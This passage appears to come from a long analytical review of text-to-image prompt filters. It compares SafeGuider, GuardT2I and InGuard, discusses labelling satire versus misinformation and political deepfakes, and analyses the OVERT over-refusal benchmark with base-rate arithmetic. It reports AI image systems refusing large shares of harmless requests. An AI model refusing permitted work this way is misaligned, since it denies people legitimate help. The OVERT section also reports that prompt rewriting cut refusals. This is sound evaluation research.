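The commercial services let through 96.00% to 99.85% of the harmless captions, but they also missed most of the sexual prompts in I2P. A high pass rate on harmless captions doesn't by itself show that a filter is accurate, because a filter that blocked nothing would let them all through. A lenient threshold probably explains some of the misses, since OpenAI's service again tended to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones in GuardT2I's own tests, with an average AUROC of 91.51%.

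GuardT2I's figures are harder to explain. According to the table, it blocked almost three quarters of the web captions and nearly half of the COCO captions, whereas its developers had reported results at a threshold that blocked 5% of harmless prompts. Qi and colleagues do not give the threshold they used for it, so the most likely explanation is that they set a much stricter one.

The miss rates do not fit that explanation well, though. At the 5% setting, GuardT2I's developers reported that an average of 11.68% of attacks succeeded across five collections of abusive prompts. Qi and colleagues' results on the corresponding collections average 12.30%. If Qi and colleagues had simply made the filter much stricter, it should have missed far fewer attacks.

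The two teams may have counted successful attacks differently, and they may not have used the same harmless prompts. Still, GuardT2I's language model was trained on captions, and its developers' examples show it reconstructing simple ones almost perfectly, so it is surprising that the system blocked half of a set of photo captions. There may have been a mistake in the set-up, or the threshold may have been poorly suited to these captions, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

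It also matters that a rival team ran the test, because developers know their own filter well and have reason to tune it carefully, but may run a competitor's on its default settings. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise tested SafeGuider against their own defence, *PromptSafe*, which estimates how harmful a prompt is and adjusts the strength of its correction to match. Across sexual, violent, political and disturbing prompts, an average of 8.33% of SafeGuider's images were unsafe, compared with 2.36% for PromptSafe and 38.19% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 without protection. The 8.33% counts images after softening, so it does not contradict SafeGuider's lower rates of missed prompts. But in each of these three papers, the developers' own filter performed best.

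The harmless prompts were probably easy for SafeGuider. Its harmless training examples and both harmless test sets consisted entirely of captions. The abusive examples came from collections of prompts for image generators, and some include phrases such as the name of an art website. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to tell captions from prompts. Testing it on harmless requests from real users of an image generator would show how much this matters.

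Another doubt about the web caption result is that the test may have included captions from training. Qi and colleagues say they tested on the 20% of captions that they had kept out of training, which would be about 1,855, but their results table labels the set "9k", close to the size of the whole collection. If training captions were included, the 0.70% false positive rate is too favourable. The COCO result does not have this problem.

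### Why 100% success can include false alarms

Qi and colleagues report that SafeGuider achieved 100% "generation success" on both sets of harmless captions. This figure is the share of prompts that produced an image, including any that were changed first.

The first step wrongly flagged 0.70% of the web captions and 0.15% of the 2,000 COCO captions, or three COCO prompts. The second step removed some words from those three prompts and the generator then made an image for each, so all three counted as successes. If the first step had refused them instead, the success rate on COCO would have been 99.85%.

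As with other prompt rewriting, the picture may not be what the user wanted. For example, an illustrator who asks for a gunshot wound for a first-aid manual might get a picture of a healthy arm. A fair count of false positives would include harmless requests that the filter altered as well as those it refused.

### InGuard: using the generator's own embeddings

Alibaba's *InGuard*, from September 2026, comes closer to such a count by reporting "benign disturbance", the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or changes so much that the image no longer fits the prompt.

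Like SafeGuider, InGuard takes its input from the image generator's text encoder. It averages the embeddings of all the tokens instead of using only the end marker. A small network then gives the prompt separate grades for pornography, gore and protected cartoon characters. The encoders in these newer generators are large language models, so the classifier benefits from their language training.

InGuard's developers compared it with a classifier built on mE5, a separate and much smaller text encoder. On sexual content, InGuard classified between 93.01% and 93.76% of prompts correctly, depending on the generator, against 90.67% for the mE5 classifier. It wrongly flagged between 3.80% and 6.56% of harmless prompts, against 8.01%. InGuard's added network has 5.8 to 15.8 million parameters, while the mE5 classifier has 282 million. These results favour reusing the generator's encoder over adding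 a compact one, but they do not show that InGuard would beat a large language model run specifically to judge prompts.

InGuard blocks the prompts with the worst grades, lets harmless ones through unchanged and alters the embeddings of those in between. It finds the directions in the embedding space that correspond to concepts such as nudity or blood, then removes part of each token's embedding along those directions. The altered embedding is (1 − γ)p + γq, where p is the original, q is the version without the harmful component and γ sets the strength of the change.

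This method turned between 29.9% and 67.6% of unsafe results into safe ones, depending on the generator. A second detector therefore checks every image about halfway through generation and can stop it.

The full test used 10,000 prompts in English and Chinese. A model that interprets images wrote most of them by describing pictures from the internet, and a language model added the cartoon characters to some of the prompts. The comparison system ran the mE5 classifier on the prompt and a separate check on the finished image. In the table, "safety" is the share of all requests that ended in a safe image or no image.

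| Image generator | Safety, separate filters | Safety, InGuard | Benign disturbance, separate filters | Benign disturbance, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

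The two systems were almost equally safe, but InGuard disturbed far fewer harmless requests, which is its main advantage. Without any filter, only 44% to 57% of requests produced a safe image.

Some of that advantage comes from different blocking rules. On a sexual content scale from 0 to 5, the separate filter blocked every prompt graded 3 or higher, while InGuard blocked only grade 5 and softened grades 3 and 4. InGuard could therefore still produce a suitable picture from a harmless prompt wrongly graded 3, which the separate filter would block. The developers acknowledge that they compared complete systems without matching their thresholds.

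Benign disturbance also covers only requests where both the prompt and the original image were safe, so stopping a prompt that looked risky but would have produced a safe image does not count. Among all requests whose original image was safe, InGuard's classifier flagged between 34.88% and 46.77%. Many of the flagged prompts did describe risky scenes that the generator did not draw, and a flag often led to softening instead of a refusal. Even so, an operator who judged errors by the image would find a much higher error rate than the table suggests.

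The training and test prompts came from different source pictures but the same production process, so the safety figures provide little evidence of performance on unfamiliar styles of prompt. The developers list robustness to deliberate rewording as future work.

### Real people and false scenes

SafeGuider's tests cover pornography, violence, hate, harassment, self-harm, shocking content and illegal activity. InGuard's tests cover pornography, gore and five cartoon characters, and its developers leave privacy and hate to future work. Neither has a category for a real person's consent or for an intention to deceive.

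In these datasets, an explicit prompt about an invented character and one about somebody's neighbour both count as sexual, so a classifier trained on them has no examples that teach it to tell the two apart.

False scenes without sex or violence have even less coverage. Among the datasets here, HateImgPrompts comes closest to covering them, since it labels a prompt about a celebrity insulting fans as hateful. But the journalists judged whether the image could spread hate, and did not record whether the celebrity existed, whether the event had happened or whether the user meant viewers to believe it. To train a filter on those differences, researchers would have to label an image's purpose as well as its content.

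## Labelling intent: the S-HArM dataset

A label for an image's purpose is useful only if different people would choose the same one. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents S-HArM, a dataset of 9,576 pairs of images and accompanying text from X and Reddit, sorted into humour or satire, art, and misinformation. The paper's best classifier was 96.6% accurate on artificial images but 71.6% on real posts.

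### How far people agree about intent

The closest test of judging intent from a prompt alone used chatbot requests. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked people to read a request, write one sentence about what the user wanted, and judge whether the request was harmful. Their agreement on harm had a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.78 for the labellers of culturally offensive prompts, who could see the resulting pictures. The chatbot requests were unusually hard to judge because the researchers chose ones that were ambiguous to an earlier classifier. Even so, a model rewarded for matching the labellers' descriptions of intent achieved the best average score on five safety tests.

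People still disagree about an image's purpose when they can see it. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues had two reviewers judge the main purpose of 200 edited photos in *Seeing the Edit* (2026). The reviewers agreed on 79%, a kappa of 0.63, and declined to answer in about 12% of ratings. They judged what an edit could plausibly be for, not what its author wanted. The researchers used AI models to label the full dataset, and hid the editing instructions from the models because the polite wording had pushed every label towards "benign". An editing instruction is a kind of prompt, so a prompt filter could make the same mistake.

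Satire is especially hard to label. For *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), two German speakers who knew German politics labelled 1,000 tweets as antagonising, critical or neither. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.57, and they often disagreed about where criticism became ridicule.

### How S-HArM's developers assigned the labels

Skoularikis and colleagues inferred the purpose of each image from where the post appeared and how other users had marked it. They did not ask the images' creators what they had intended or judge each image themselves.

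| Label | Posts from X | Posts from Reddit | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour or satire | 436 | 2,756 | A volunteer ticked a satire box on X, or the post was in a meme forum or carried a meme tag on Reddit |
| Art | 1,596 | 1,596 | The post was in a community or forum category for AI pictures |
| Misinformation | 3,192 | 0 | A volunteer ticked a misinformation box on X and no satire box |

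The volunteers write for Community Notes, a system that lets X users add explanations to misleading posts. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduces the form they fill in, which includes an option for a joke or satire "that might be misinterpreted as a fact". S-HArM's humour label covers posts for which a volunteer ticked that option as well as posts marked as clearly satirical, so it includes jokes that at least one volunteer thought people might believe.

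The developers kept only Reddit posts with an upvote ratio above 0.9 and checked 20 posts from each forum by hand. They found no forum that consistently represented misinformation, so all the examples in that category come from X.

A misinformation label shows that a volunteer considered a post misleading, not that its author meant to deceive. The person posting may have believed the picture was real and may not have made it. The developers also describe no requirement that other volunteers endorse a note, and only about 11.5% of proposed notes reach the consensus needed for publication, according to a figure cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026).

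The volunteers' satire labels have problems too. In *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation*, Jude and Matamoros-Fernández (2025) studied published notes on posts marked as satirical and found that volunteers mostly asked whether a post was true or false, and paid little attention to its point or potential harm.

To find AI-generated images on X, Skoularikis and colleagues searched the notes on humorous and misleading posts for terms such as "AI". Chrysidis and colleagues later found that about 40% of notes on AI-generated images do not mention AI, so the search would have missed posts with such notes. It may also have picked up some genuine photographs, since a detector classed only 82% of S-HArM's images as synthetic.

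### From artificial images to real posts

The developers had too few real examples to train on, so they reserved all 9,576 for testing. For training, they collected other posts with ordinary pictures, labelled them in much the same way, and remade each picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. They used three methods, working mainly from the original picture, from a machine-written description of it, or from both equally. Each method produced 87,522 images, which they paired with the original posts' text. They kept a fifth of the pairs for validation.

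A model called CLIP turned the images and text into embeddings, and a small network learned to predict the label from them. The developers tried 17 designs, some much more complex, but joining the two embeddings worked best. They also tested Llama 3.2, a general model that can interpret images, without training it for the task. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real posts |
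|---|---|
| Trained network, image only | 62.94% |
| Trained network, post text only | 65.43% |
| Trained network, image and text | 71.60% |
| Llama 3.2, asked directly | 50.09% |
| Llama 3.2, told to choose misinformation over satire when torn between them | 62.28% |
| Llama 3.2, same instruction, after first describing the image | 66.65% |

*The trained networks in this table learned from images remade mainly from the original pictures.*

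Adding one sentence that told Llama to decide doubtful cases against the satirist raised its accuracy by 12 points. An operator who tuned a filter for overall accuracy could do the same without noticing that the filter misclassified more satire.

The best network's accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the real posts than on the artificial validation images. It did worst on satire from X, labelling only 13.56% of posts correctly, or about 59 of 436. For other posts from X, it correctly labelled 85.59% of the misinformation and 72.71% of the art.

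Skoularikis and colleagues attribute the failure on satire to a shortage of satirical X posts in training. About 89% of the training posts from X were misinformation, so the network may have learned to associate the style of X posts with misinformation. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the network recognised most of the art from X even though its training data contained none.

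The results table understates the problem by giving a "balanced accuracy" of 75.49% for X, when the three category scores average 57.3%. The higher figure is close to the share of all X posts labelled correctly, in which the 436 satirical posts carry little weight.

Nguyen and colleagues' model also did poorly on humour, recognising only 5% of humorous edits. On types of edit missing from its training data, the main purpose it assigned matched the reference label 51.2% of the time, while always answering "benign" would have matched 79.2% of the time.

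### What a prompt filter does not have

S-HArM's labels draw on the image, the accompanying post, and where it was published, none of which a prompt filter receives. Many labels also depend on how people reacted to the post.

One of the dataset's examples shows how much intent can depend on the text posted with an image. The text reads "Ancient stone in Antarctica. Nobody's talking about it. I wonder why." The picture serves as evidence for a conspiracy theory, but the prompt might have asked only for an ancient stone in the Antarctic, which would also suit the cover of a fantasy novel. The user can add the false claim after the service has generated the image.

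The 65.43% score for text alone is therefore a poor estimate of how well a prompt classifier could do, because that text was written for an audience and often contained the claim. The image-only score is a better guide, since a prompt describes roughly what the picture will show. When the developers trained the image-only network on pictures generated from machine-written descriptions, it still scored 61.62% on real posts, which suggests that a short description can preserve most of the clues this network used.

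A reasonable guess is that a classifier reading only prompts would get a little over 60% right on these three categories. S-HArM can't be used to test this guess because it doesn't contain the prompts behind its real images. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting misinformation in text, calls the difficulty of telling satire from misinformation a "structural limitation" of any classifier that analyses language without access to the author's intent or the wider context.

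A prompt classifier could still learn that certain requests lead to deceptive posts more often than others. That would help an operator estimate risk across many users, but it would be weak grounds for accusing any one user of planning to deceive people.

### Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian election

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2026), Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the federal election on 28 April. Their detector flagged 5.9% of the images as deepfakes, a term they use for any AI-generated image. An AI model then assigned each flagged image to one of seven categories, based on the image and its accompanying text.

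| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Defamatory | Mocks or attacks people or groups |
| Conspiratorial | Suggests hidden control or corruption |
| Propaganda | Promotes a leader, party or ideology |
| Fabricated | Imitates a realistic scene or news image |
| Benign | Makes a symbolic or satirical political point |
| Hate | Targets an identity group |
| Non-political | Is artistic or unrelated to politics |

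The researchers state that these categories describe the message a post appears to convey, "not the author's true motivation". A cartoonish picture mocking a party leader could count as either defamatory or benign. The researchers report no human check of the intent labels, so it is unclear how consistently the model distinguished between the two.

According to the paper's summary, most detected deepfakes were benign or non-political, but the exact share was 49.4%. Deepfakes received 0.5% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones received about 0.1%. Fabricated images, which are the most likely to pass for news, were less common but drew more views than most of the other political categories.

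The detector's errors affect these shares. In a test on images from the same platforms, it correctly identified 99.2% of real images and 77.9% of fakes. If those rates held throughout, about one in eight flagged images would be real, because real images far outnumbered fakes. The researchers acknowledge that many of the "non-political deepfakes" were simple logo edits or overlays.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports a similar pattern from interviews in Taiwan and India. People working against political deception there had expected mostly deceptive fakes of candidates and events, but saw relatively few. The Indian technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told the researchers that people were using deepfakes for voter outreach and political memes.

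Proportions among posts are only a rough guide to proportions among prompts. The Canadian sample came from election-related searches and forums, so it leaves out most birthday cards and product pictures, as well as sexual images traded in private groups. Hundreds of accounts can also post an image made from a single prompt, and a user may try twenty prompts without posting any of the results.

Existing filters also affect what researchers can count, since a refused request produces no image. Some posted fakes never passed through a company's prompt filter because people made them with ordinary editing software or ran a model on their own computers. The share of deceptive prompts at a hosted service could therefore be higher or lower than the share of deceptive posts.

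### Believable fakes and obvious fictions

In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sort political deepfakes by whether they look realistic and whether they flatter or attack their subject. They applied the scheme to 70 examples from the 2024 US presidential election. The prompts in the table are invented.

| Type | Share of the sample | Prompt that might produce it |
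|---|---|---|
| Darkfake: realistic, negative | 11.6% | "A photo of Mayor Orla Venn taking an envelope of cash from a builder" |
| Glowfake: realistic, positive | 10.1% | "A photo of Mayor Orla Venn carrying a child out of a flooded house" |
| Foefake: unrealistic, negative | 34.8% | "Mayor Orla Venn as a dragon asleep on the town's gold" |
| Fanfake: unrealistic, positive | 43.5% | "Mayor Orla Venn as a superhero flying over the town hall" |

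The sample is small, with about eight darkfakes, and comes from a database of recorded incidents, so the percentages may not hold more widely. But the types are useful for thinking about filters, because you can often tell from a prompt whether a scene is possible. A filter that let impossible scenes through would allow the dragon and the superhero, along with much political satire.

Satire is hard to identify when it depends on a plausible scene, because its prompt can use the same words as one meant for reporting or deception, as in the earlier versions of the mayor's bribery scene. A glowfake is even harder for a filter to notice, because its prompt contains nothing that sounds harmful. Yet a false rescue could mislead voters as much as a false bribe.

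### Blocking by content or protecting satire

One argument for blocking certain content regardless of its purpose is that anyone can claim to be joking. *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019) describes fake news publishers who put small satire badges at the bottom of their pages after platforms began to demote false stories. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández warn that people can excuse harmful falsehoods as "just a joke".

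Content meant as satire can also mislead people. Hawaii argued in defense of its election deepfake law that people had mistaken headlines from the satirical site The Babylon Bee for real news, according to *In a big win for free speech judge blocks Hawaii law* (2026) in The Federalist, a conservative outlet that opposed the law.

However, a content rule can be very broad. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a collection of prompts for testing image generators, treats caricatures of political leaders as risky, along with recognisable images of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, including official portraits. A filter trained to match those labels would refuse a teacher who wanted a portrait of a president for a history lesson.

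Wack and colleagues argue against such a broad approach because it risks treating satire like a malicious attack by a foreign actor and restricting legitimate political expression. Several US judges have objected to state laws on related grounds. In January 2026 a federal judge permanently blocked Hawaii's law, which had made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or chances, according to Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said legislators had rejected requests to exempt parody and satire. The court objected that risk was judged under the law "based solely on the value judgments and biases of the enforcement agency", as quoted in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Hawaii court blocks state’s satire censorship law*.

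In August 2025, another federal judge had struck down a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes reported by users (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). In September 2026, a third judge ruled that Montana could not stop a former legislator and a political committee from using AI-generated ads in that year's election (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). Montana's law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content.

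These rulings restrict governments, so a company can still refuse satire on its own service. But a company that guesses a user's purpose from a prompt also relies on its own view of which political messages are dangerous.

The argument for blocking by content is strongest for sexual images of real people. Calling such an image a parody does not mean the person consented to it, and Ding and Suresh's point that obvious fakes still cause harm also applies. The argument is weaker for political images, because researchers have found many that are harmless or plainly fictional, and the classifiers tested so far are especially poor at recognising humour. A narrower rule could block only realistic pictures of named people in plausible but damaging scenes. It would allow the dragon image but would still block the newspaper's illustration for the mayor's trial.

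## Harmless prompts refused: the OVERT benchmark

An image system over-refuses when it refuses harmless requests that look risky. For example, it might refuse a news desk's request for an illustration for a bribery trial because the prompt names a mayor and an envelope of cash. Ordinary photo captions rarely mention crime, sex or violence, so testing with them reveals little over-refusal. To measure it, *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compiled 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones, and tested five image systems on samples of these prompts.

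### Writing the prompts

The researchers started with plain, harmless questions that chatbots are prone to refuse, taken from the WildGuardMix collection. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned each question into image prompts and added variations. For example, a question about James Bond's driving licence number became a request for a picture of his driving record. Most of the existing questions about violence and discrimination were too mild or too absurd to provoke refusals, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those two categories, including one for a scene from a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger.

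The researchers also used Gemini to label each prompt as harmless or harmful, and discarded those labelled harmful. Because Gemini had also written the prompts, two of the researchers checked its labels on 100 prompts from each of the nine categories. In every category, they agreed that at least 92% of the prompts labelled harmless were harmless, and they agreed on all 100 prompts about individuals' privacy.

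In the last step, the researchers gave each prompt to Chameleon-7B, an open model, eight times and kept the prompts it refused often enough. One refusal was enough for both privacy categories and for sexual content, but a prompt about illegal activities stayed in only if Chameleon refused it all eight times. The human check appears to have come before this step. Chameleon probably refused prompts more often if Gemini had wrongly called them harmless, so the finished set may contain a larger share of harmful prompts than the check found.

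Gemini created the harmful set by rewriting the prompts in OVERT-mini, a subset with 200 harmless prompts from each category. It changed each prompt as little as possible to make it harmful. For example, the dagger on stage became a dagger beside a body at a crime scene. After filtering, 1,785 prompts remained. The researchers read a random sample of 200 and judged 4.5% of them safe.

### Counting refusals

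The researchers tested Google's Imagen 3, Black Forest Labs' FLUX1.1 Pro, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and OpenAI's DALL·E 3. They tested two versions of DALL·E 3, the web version in ChatGPT and the programming interface (API) that developers use to build the model into their own products.

These systems signal a refusal in different ways. Imagen 3 and the DALL·E 3 API return an error message, while FLUX returns a black image. For DALL·E 3's web version, the researchers searched each reply for the wording of a refusal. They tested 100 prompts per category on that version instead of 200. Stable Diffusion is an open model with no built-in refusals, so they added a separate checker for finished images and counted each flagged image as a refusal. They also chose FLUX's strictest safety setting and told DALL·E 3 not to rewrite the prompts.

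A refusal in these tests may not come from a prompt filter. The researchers report that FLUX and Stable Diffusion checked only the finished image, so their refusals are not evidence about prompt filtering. Imagen 3 and DALL·E 3 checked both the prompt and the image, and ChatGPT itself could also decline requests made on the web. Someone testing from outside usually can't tell which layer stopped a request.

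### Refusals by category

Each cell shows the percentage of harmless prompts that the system refused, then the percentage of harmful ones.

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, API | DALL·E 3, web | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (individual) | 36.0 / 58.5 | 7.5 / 55.0 | 88.0 / 93.0 | 14.5 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Privacy (public) | 17.5 / 33.3 | 22.0 / 76.8 | 91.0 / 94.0 | 3.0 / 5.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
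| Copyright | 9.5 / 14.5 | 5.5 / 34.5 | 47.0 / 72.0 | 3.0 / 11.5 | 0.5 / 0.0 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 / 23.2 | 11.0 / 16.0 | 28.0 / 60.0 | 34.5 / 58.8 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 / 54.0 | 9.0 / 74.2 | 10.0 / 57.0 | 35.0 / 92.4 | 4.0 / 6.1 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 / 100.0 | 34.0 / 98.5 | 36.5 / 100.0 | 62.0 / 99.5 | 7.5 / 16.5 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 / 58.9 | 42.5 / 48.7 | 74.0 / 67.0 | 72.5 / 58.4 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
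| Unethical or unsafe acts | 19.5 / 34.7 | 20.0 / 57.8 | 57.0 / 75.0 | 12.5 / 58.3 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 / 60.0 | 15.0 / 53.5 | 34.0 / 69.0 | 86.5 / 97.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Average | 29.1 / 48.6 | 18.5 / 57.2 | 51.7 / 76.3 | 35.9 / 54.6 | 2.0 / 3.0 |

The web version of DALL·E 3 refused 88% of harmless prompts about individuals' privacy, while the API, which offers the same image model, refused 7.5%. The web version also refused 93% of the harmful prompts, so its decisions depended very little on whether a prompt was harmful. The API let through many more harmful prompts, but it was about seven times as likely to refuse a harmful prompt as a harmless one. FLUX refused a slightly larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

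Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied a stricter policy on the web because the general public uses it. Another possible cause is the chatbot, which processes the prompt before the image model does and may have mistaken a prompt for a picture of a driving record for a request for personal data.

The two privacy categories have less to do with deepfakes than their names suggest, because neither is about a person's likeness. The "individual" prompts concern records and personal data, and the "public" ones concern information that organisations already publish, such as the visiting hours of Buckingham Palace. The James Bond prompt still raises a familiar difficulty, because a filter can identify it as harmless only by recognising that Bond is fictional.

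OVERT's sexual content category is the closest to non-consensual intimate imagery. In this category, the API, the web version, Imagen 3 and FLUX each refused at least 98.5% of the harmful prompts, but also between 34% and 68% of the harmless ones. One of OVERT's harmless examples is a school nurse with leaflets about safe sex. A service that bans sexual images can therefore refuse nearly all plainly worded requests for them, but also refuse many people who have a legitimate reason to mention sex.

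In the category of illegal activities, FLUX and the web version refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. The researchers give the example of a video game scene about planning drug-smuggling routes, which was refused while a realistic version of the same scene was accepted. They see a possible flaw in the refusal mechanisms. The selection step probably contributed, since Chameleon had already refused every harmless prompt in this category eight times, while the harmful versions were not selected this way. The uneven selection also means that a higher refusal rate for illegal activities than for copyright does not show that systems handle copyright better.

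Some of the refusals may have been justified, because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful picture. Three AI models that interpret images judged the output. For Stable Diffusion, which drew nearly everything, a majority of them classified the picture as harmful for 10.8% of the harmless prompts overall and 22% of those involving copyright. If a refusal counts as correct whenever the picture would have been harmful, the benchmark's over-refusal rates are somewhat too high.

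### The correlation between safety and over-refusal

Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between over-refusal on harmless prompts and safety on harmful ones. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or if at least two of the three judging models labeled the picture harmless.

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same results. If d is the difference between a result's positions in the two orderings and n is the number of results, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties. It is 1 when the orderings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

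The researchers plot 20 results, one for each system in each of four broad groups of categories. Averaging the published rates within those groups gives a correlation of about 0.9 with or without Stable Diffusion, the one system that refused almost nothing, so the pattern does not depend on that system.

Different thresholds alone would produce such a pattern, but a better filter can reduce both kinds of error. On average, the DALL·E 3 API refused fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a text filter built on a language model.

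The safety scores also depend heavily on whether the judging models were given the prompt as well as the image. They rated Stable Diffusion's response to harmful prompts about individuals' privacy as safe in 7.5% of cases when given both, and in 57.5% when given only the image. A picture of an identity document, for example, may look ordinary until the viewer knows whose details it is supposed to show. The same would apply to a realistic picture of a bribe that never took place, which is a reason to include the prompt when checking images.

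### What rewriting did to the meaning

The researchers then tested whether rewriting prompts could get harmless requests accepted. They told Gemini to rewrite prompts from two categories without changing their meaning, and people judged whether the meaning had stayed the same.

| Harmless prompts | Meaning kept | Imagen 3 refusals | DALL·E 3 web refusals | FLUX1.1 Pro refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
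| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Rewriting the prompts reduced refusals everywhere, but it did not always give more users what they wanted. Imagen 3 accepted 52% of the original harmless prompts about illegal activities. It accepted 98% after rewriting, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts still asked for what the user wanted. Rewriting every prompt would therefore have left Imagen's users slightly worse off in this category. It could have helped users of the web version of DALL·E 3, which had accepted only 26% of the original prompts.

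Gemini's rewrites usually preserved a prompt's meaning when they added a reassuring context, such as an educational purpose, but often distorted it when they replaced the sensitive term. An operator could limit this distortion by rewriting only the prompts its filter flags.

*SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences that alter prompts, using collections of risky prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. PromptGuard raised the share of safe images from 85.26% to 96.92%, but the score for how closely images matched their prompts fell from 33.57 to 25.06. SAFREE reached 93.84% safety with a match score of 32.34. Some loss of match is desirable when the prompt asks for something harmful, so these scores overstate how much honest users lose. Comparing the two methods is more informative, because SAFREE achieved most of PromptGuard's safety gain with a much smaller drop in match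 score.

### Newer tests

OVERT appeared in May 2025, and the services it tested have since changed or gained successors. Its prompts are still useful for testing filters separately from the rest of a service. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested several detectors on 1,600 of the harmless prompts, after using another 200 to adapt the trainable ones. Latent Guard, which compares a prompt with a list of forbidden concepts, blocked 14% to 16% of the test prompts, depending on the image generator. GuardT2I, which turns a prompt's embedding back into words, blocked 26% to 33%.

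Zhang and colleagues had reported a similar figure for Latent Guard on OVERT, 16.75%, but only 0.83% for GuardT2I. They counted a false positive when a filter blocked a prompt whose image was safe, whereas Li and colleagues judged the prompt itself. This difference can hardly explain the much lower GuardT2I figure, since most OVERT prompts produce safe images. A much more lenient threshold is more likely. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many harmful prompts GuardT2I missed at the setting they used, so it may have missed many. Its results also varied widely between the earlier tests on captions, so an operator should not rely on any single published error rate for it.

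The most useful new figures for whole services come from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes. Dai, Liu and colleagues wrote 1,831 neutral descriptions of people and scenes and requested three images for each. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of requests. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2%, including 44.0% of requests in the race category and 29.9% in the religion category. One prompt it refused all three times described a bartender after taking a customer's order.

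Dai and colleagues did not choose their prompts to provoke refusals, so the 21.2% is more troubling than a similar figure on OVERT. It does not measure how often refusals occur in everyday use, however, because all the prompts came from recorded stereotypes. Some were too abstract to draw, such as one about a people's "social and cultural outlook", and Nano Banana 2 sometimes returned text for such requests. Some apparent refusals may therefore have been failures to interpret the prompt.

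Requests that name real people are more relevant to deepfakes. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image models in March 2026 with prompts about celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly all prompts that asked only for a depiction of a named celebrity or character, but fewer of those for logos. Across all 1,809 prompts, including some that described the subject without naming it, refusal rates ranged from zero for three open models that the researchers ran themselves to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Stability AI's hosted models refused about 1%.

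Whether those refusals are errors depends on the operator's rules. A rule against all celebrity images blocks celebrity deepfakes, but it also blocks a fan's birthday card. Hoag and colleagues measured refusals without labelling the requests harmless or harmful, so their results show how strict each service is but not how accurate it is.

Frequent refusals don't guarantee that a service stops harmful requests either. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven image generators on requests for pictures that do not look shocking but could help someone cause harm. On average, the generators refused only 2.45% of these requests. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive fiction, GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. This is only one refusal, but together with GPT Image 2's low refusal rate on neutral prompts, it suggests that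 the model's remaining false positives may occur mostly on prompts with alarming words.

None of these figures is a false positive rate for ordinary traffic. To estimate that rate, an operator would need people to judge a random sample of real prompts, preferably with some knowledge of what the users wanted. OpenAI has published figures for wrongly refused requests, but the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports only how much harmful material the filters catch.

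### From error rates to numbers of people

Even a filter with a low false positive rate can wrongly block many prompts when abuse is rare. As an invented example, suppose a service receives 10 million prompts, 1 in 1,000 of them is abusive, and its filter has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

| | Abusive prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 199,800 |
| Let through | 500 | 9,790,200 |
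| All | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |

The filter blocks 209,300 prompts, of which 9,500 are abusive, so its precision is about 4.5%. In general, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. Catching every abusive prompt at the same false positive rate would raise precision to only 4.8%.

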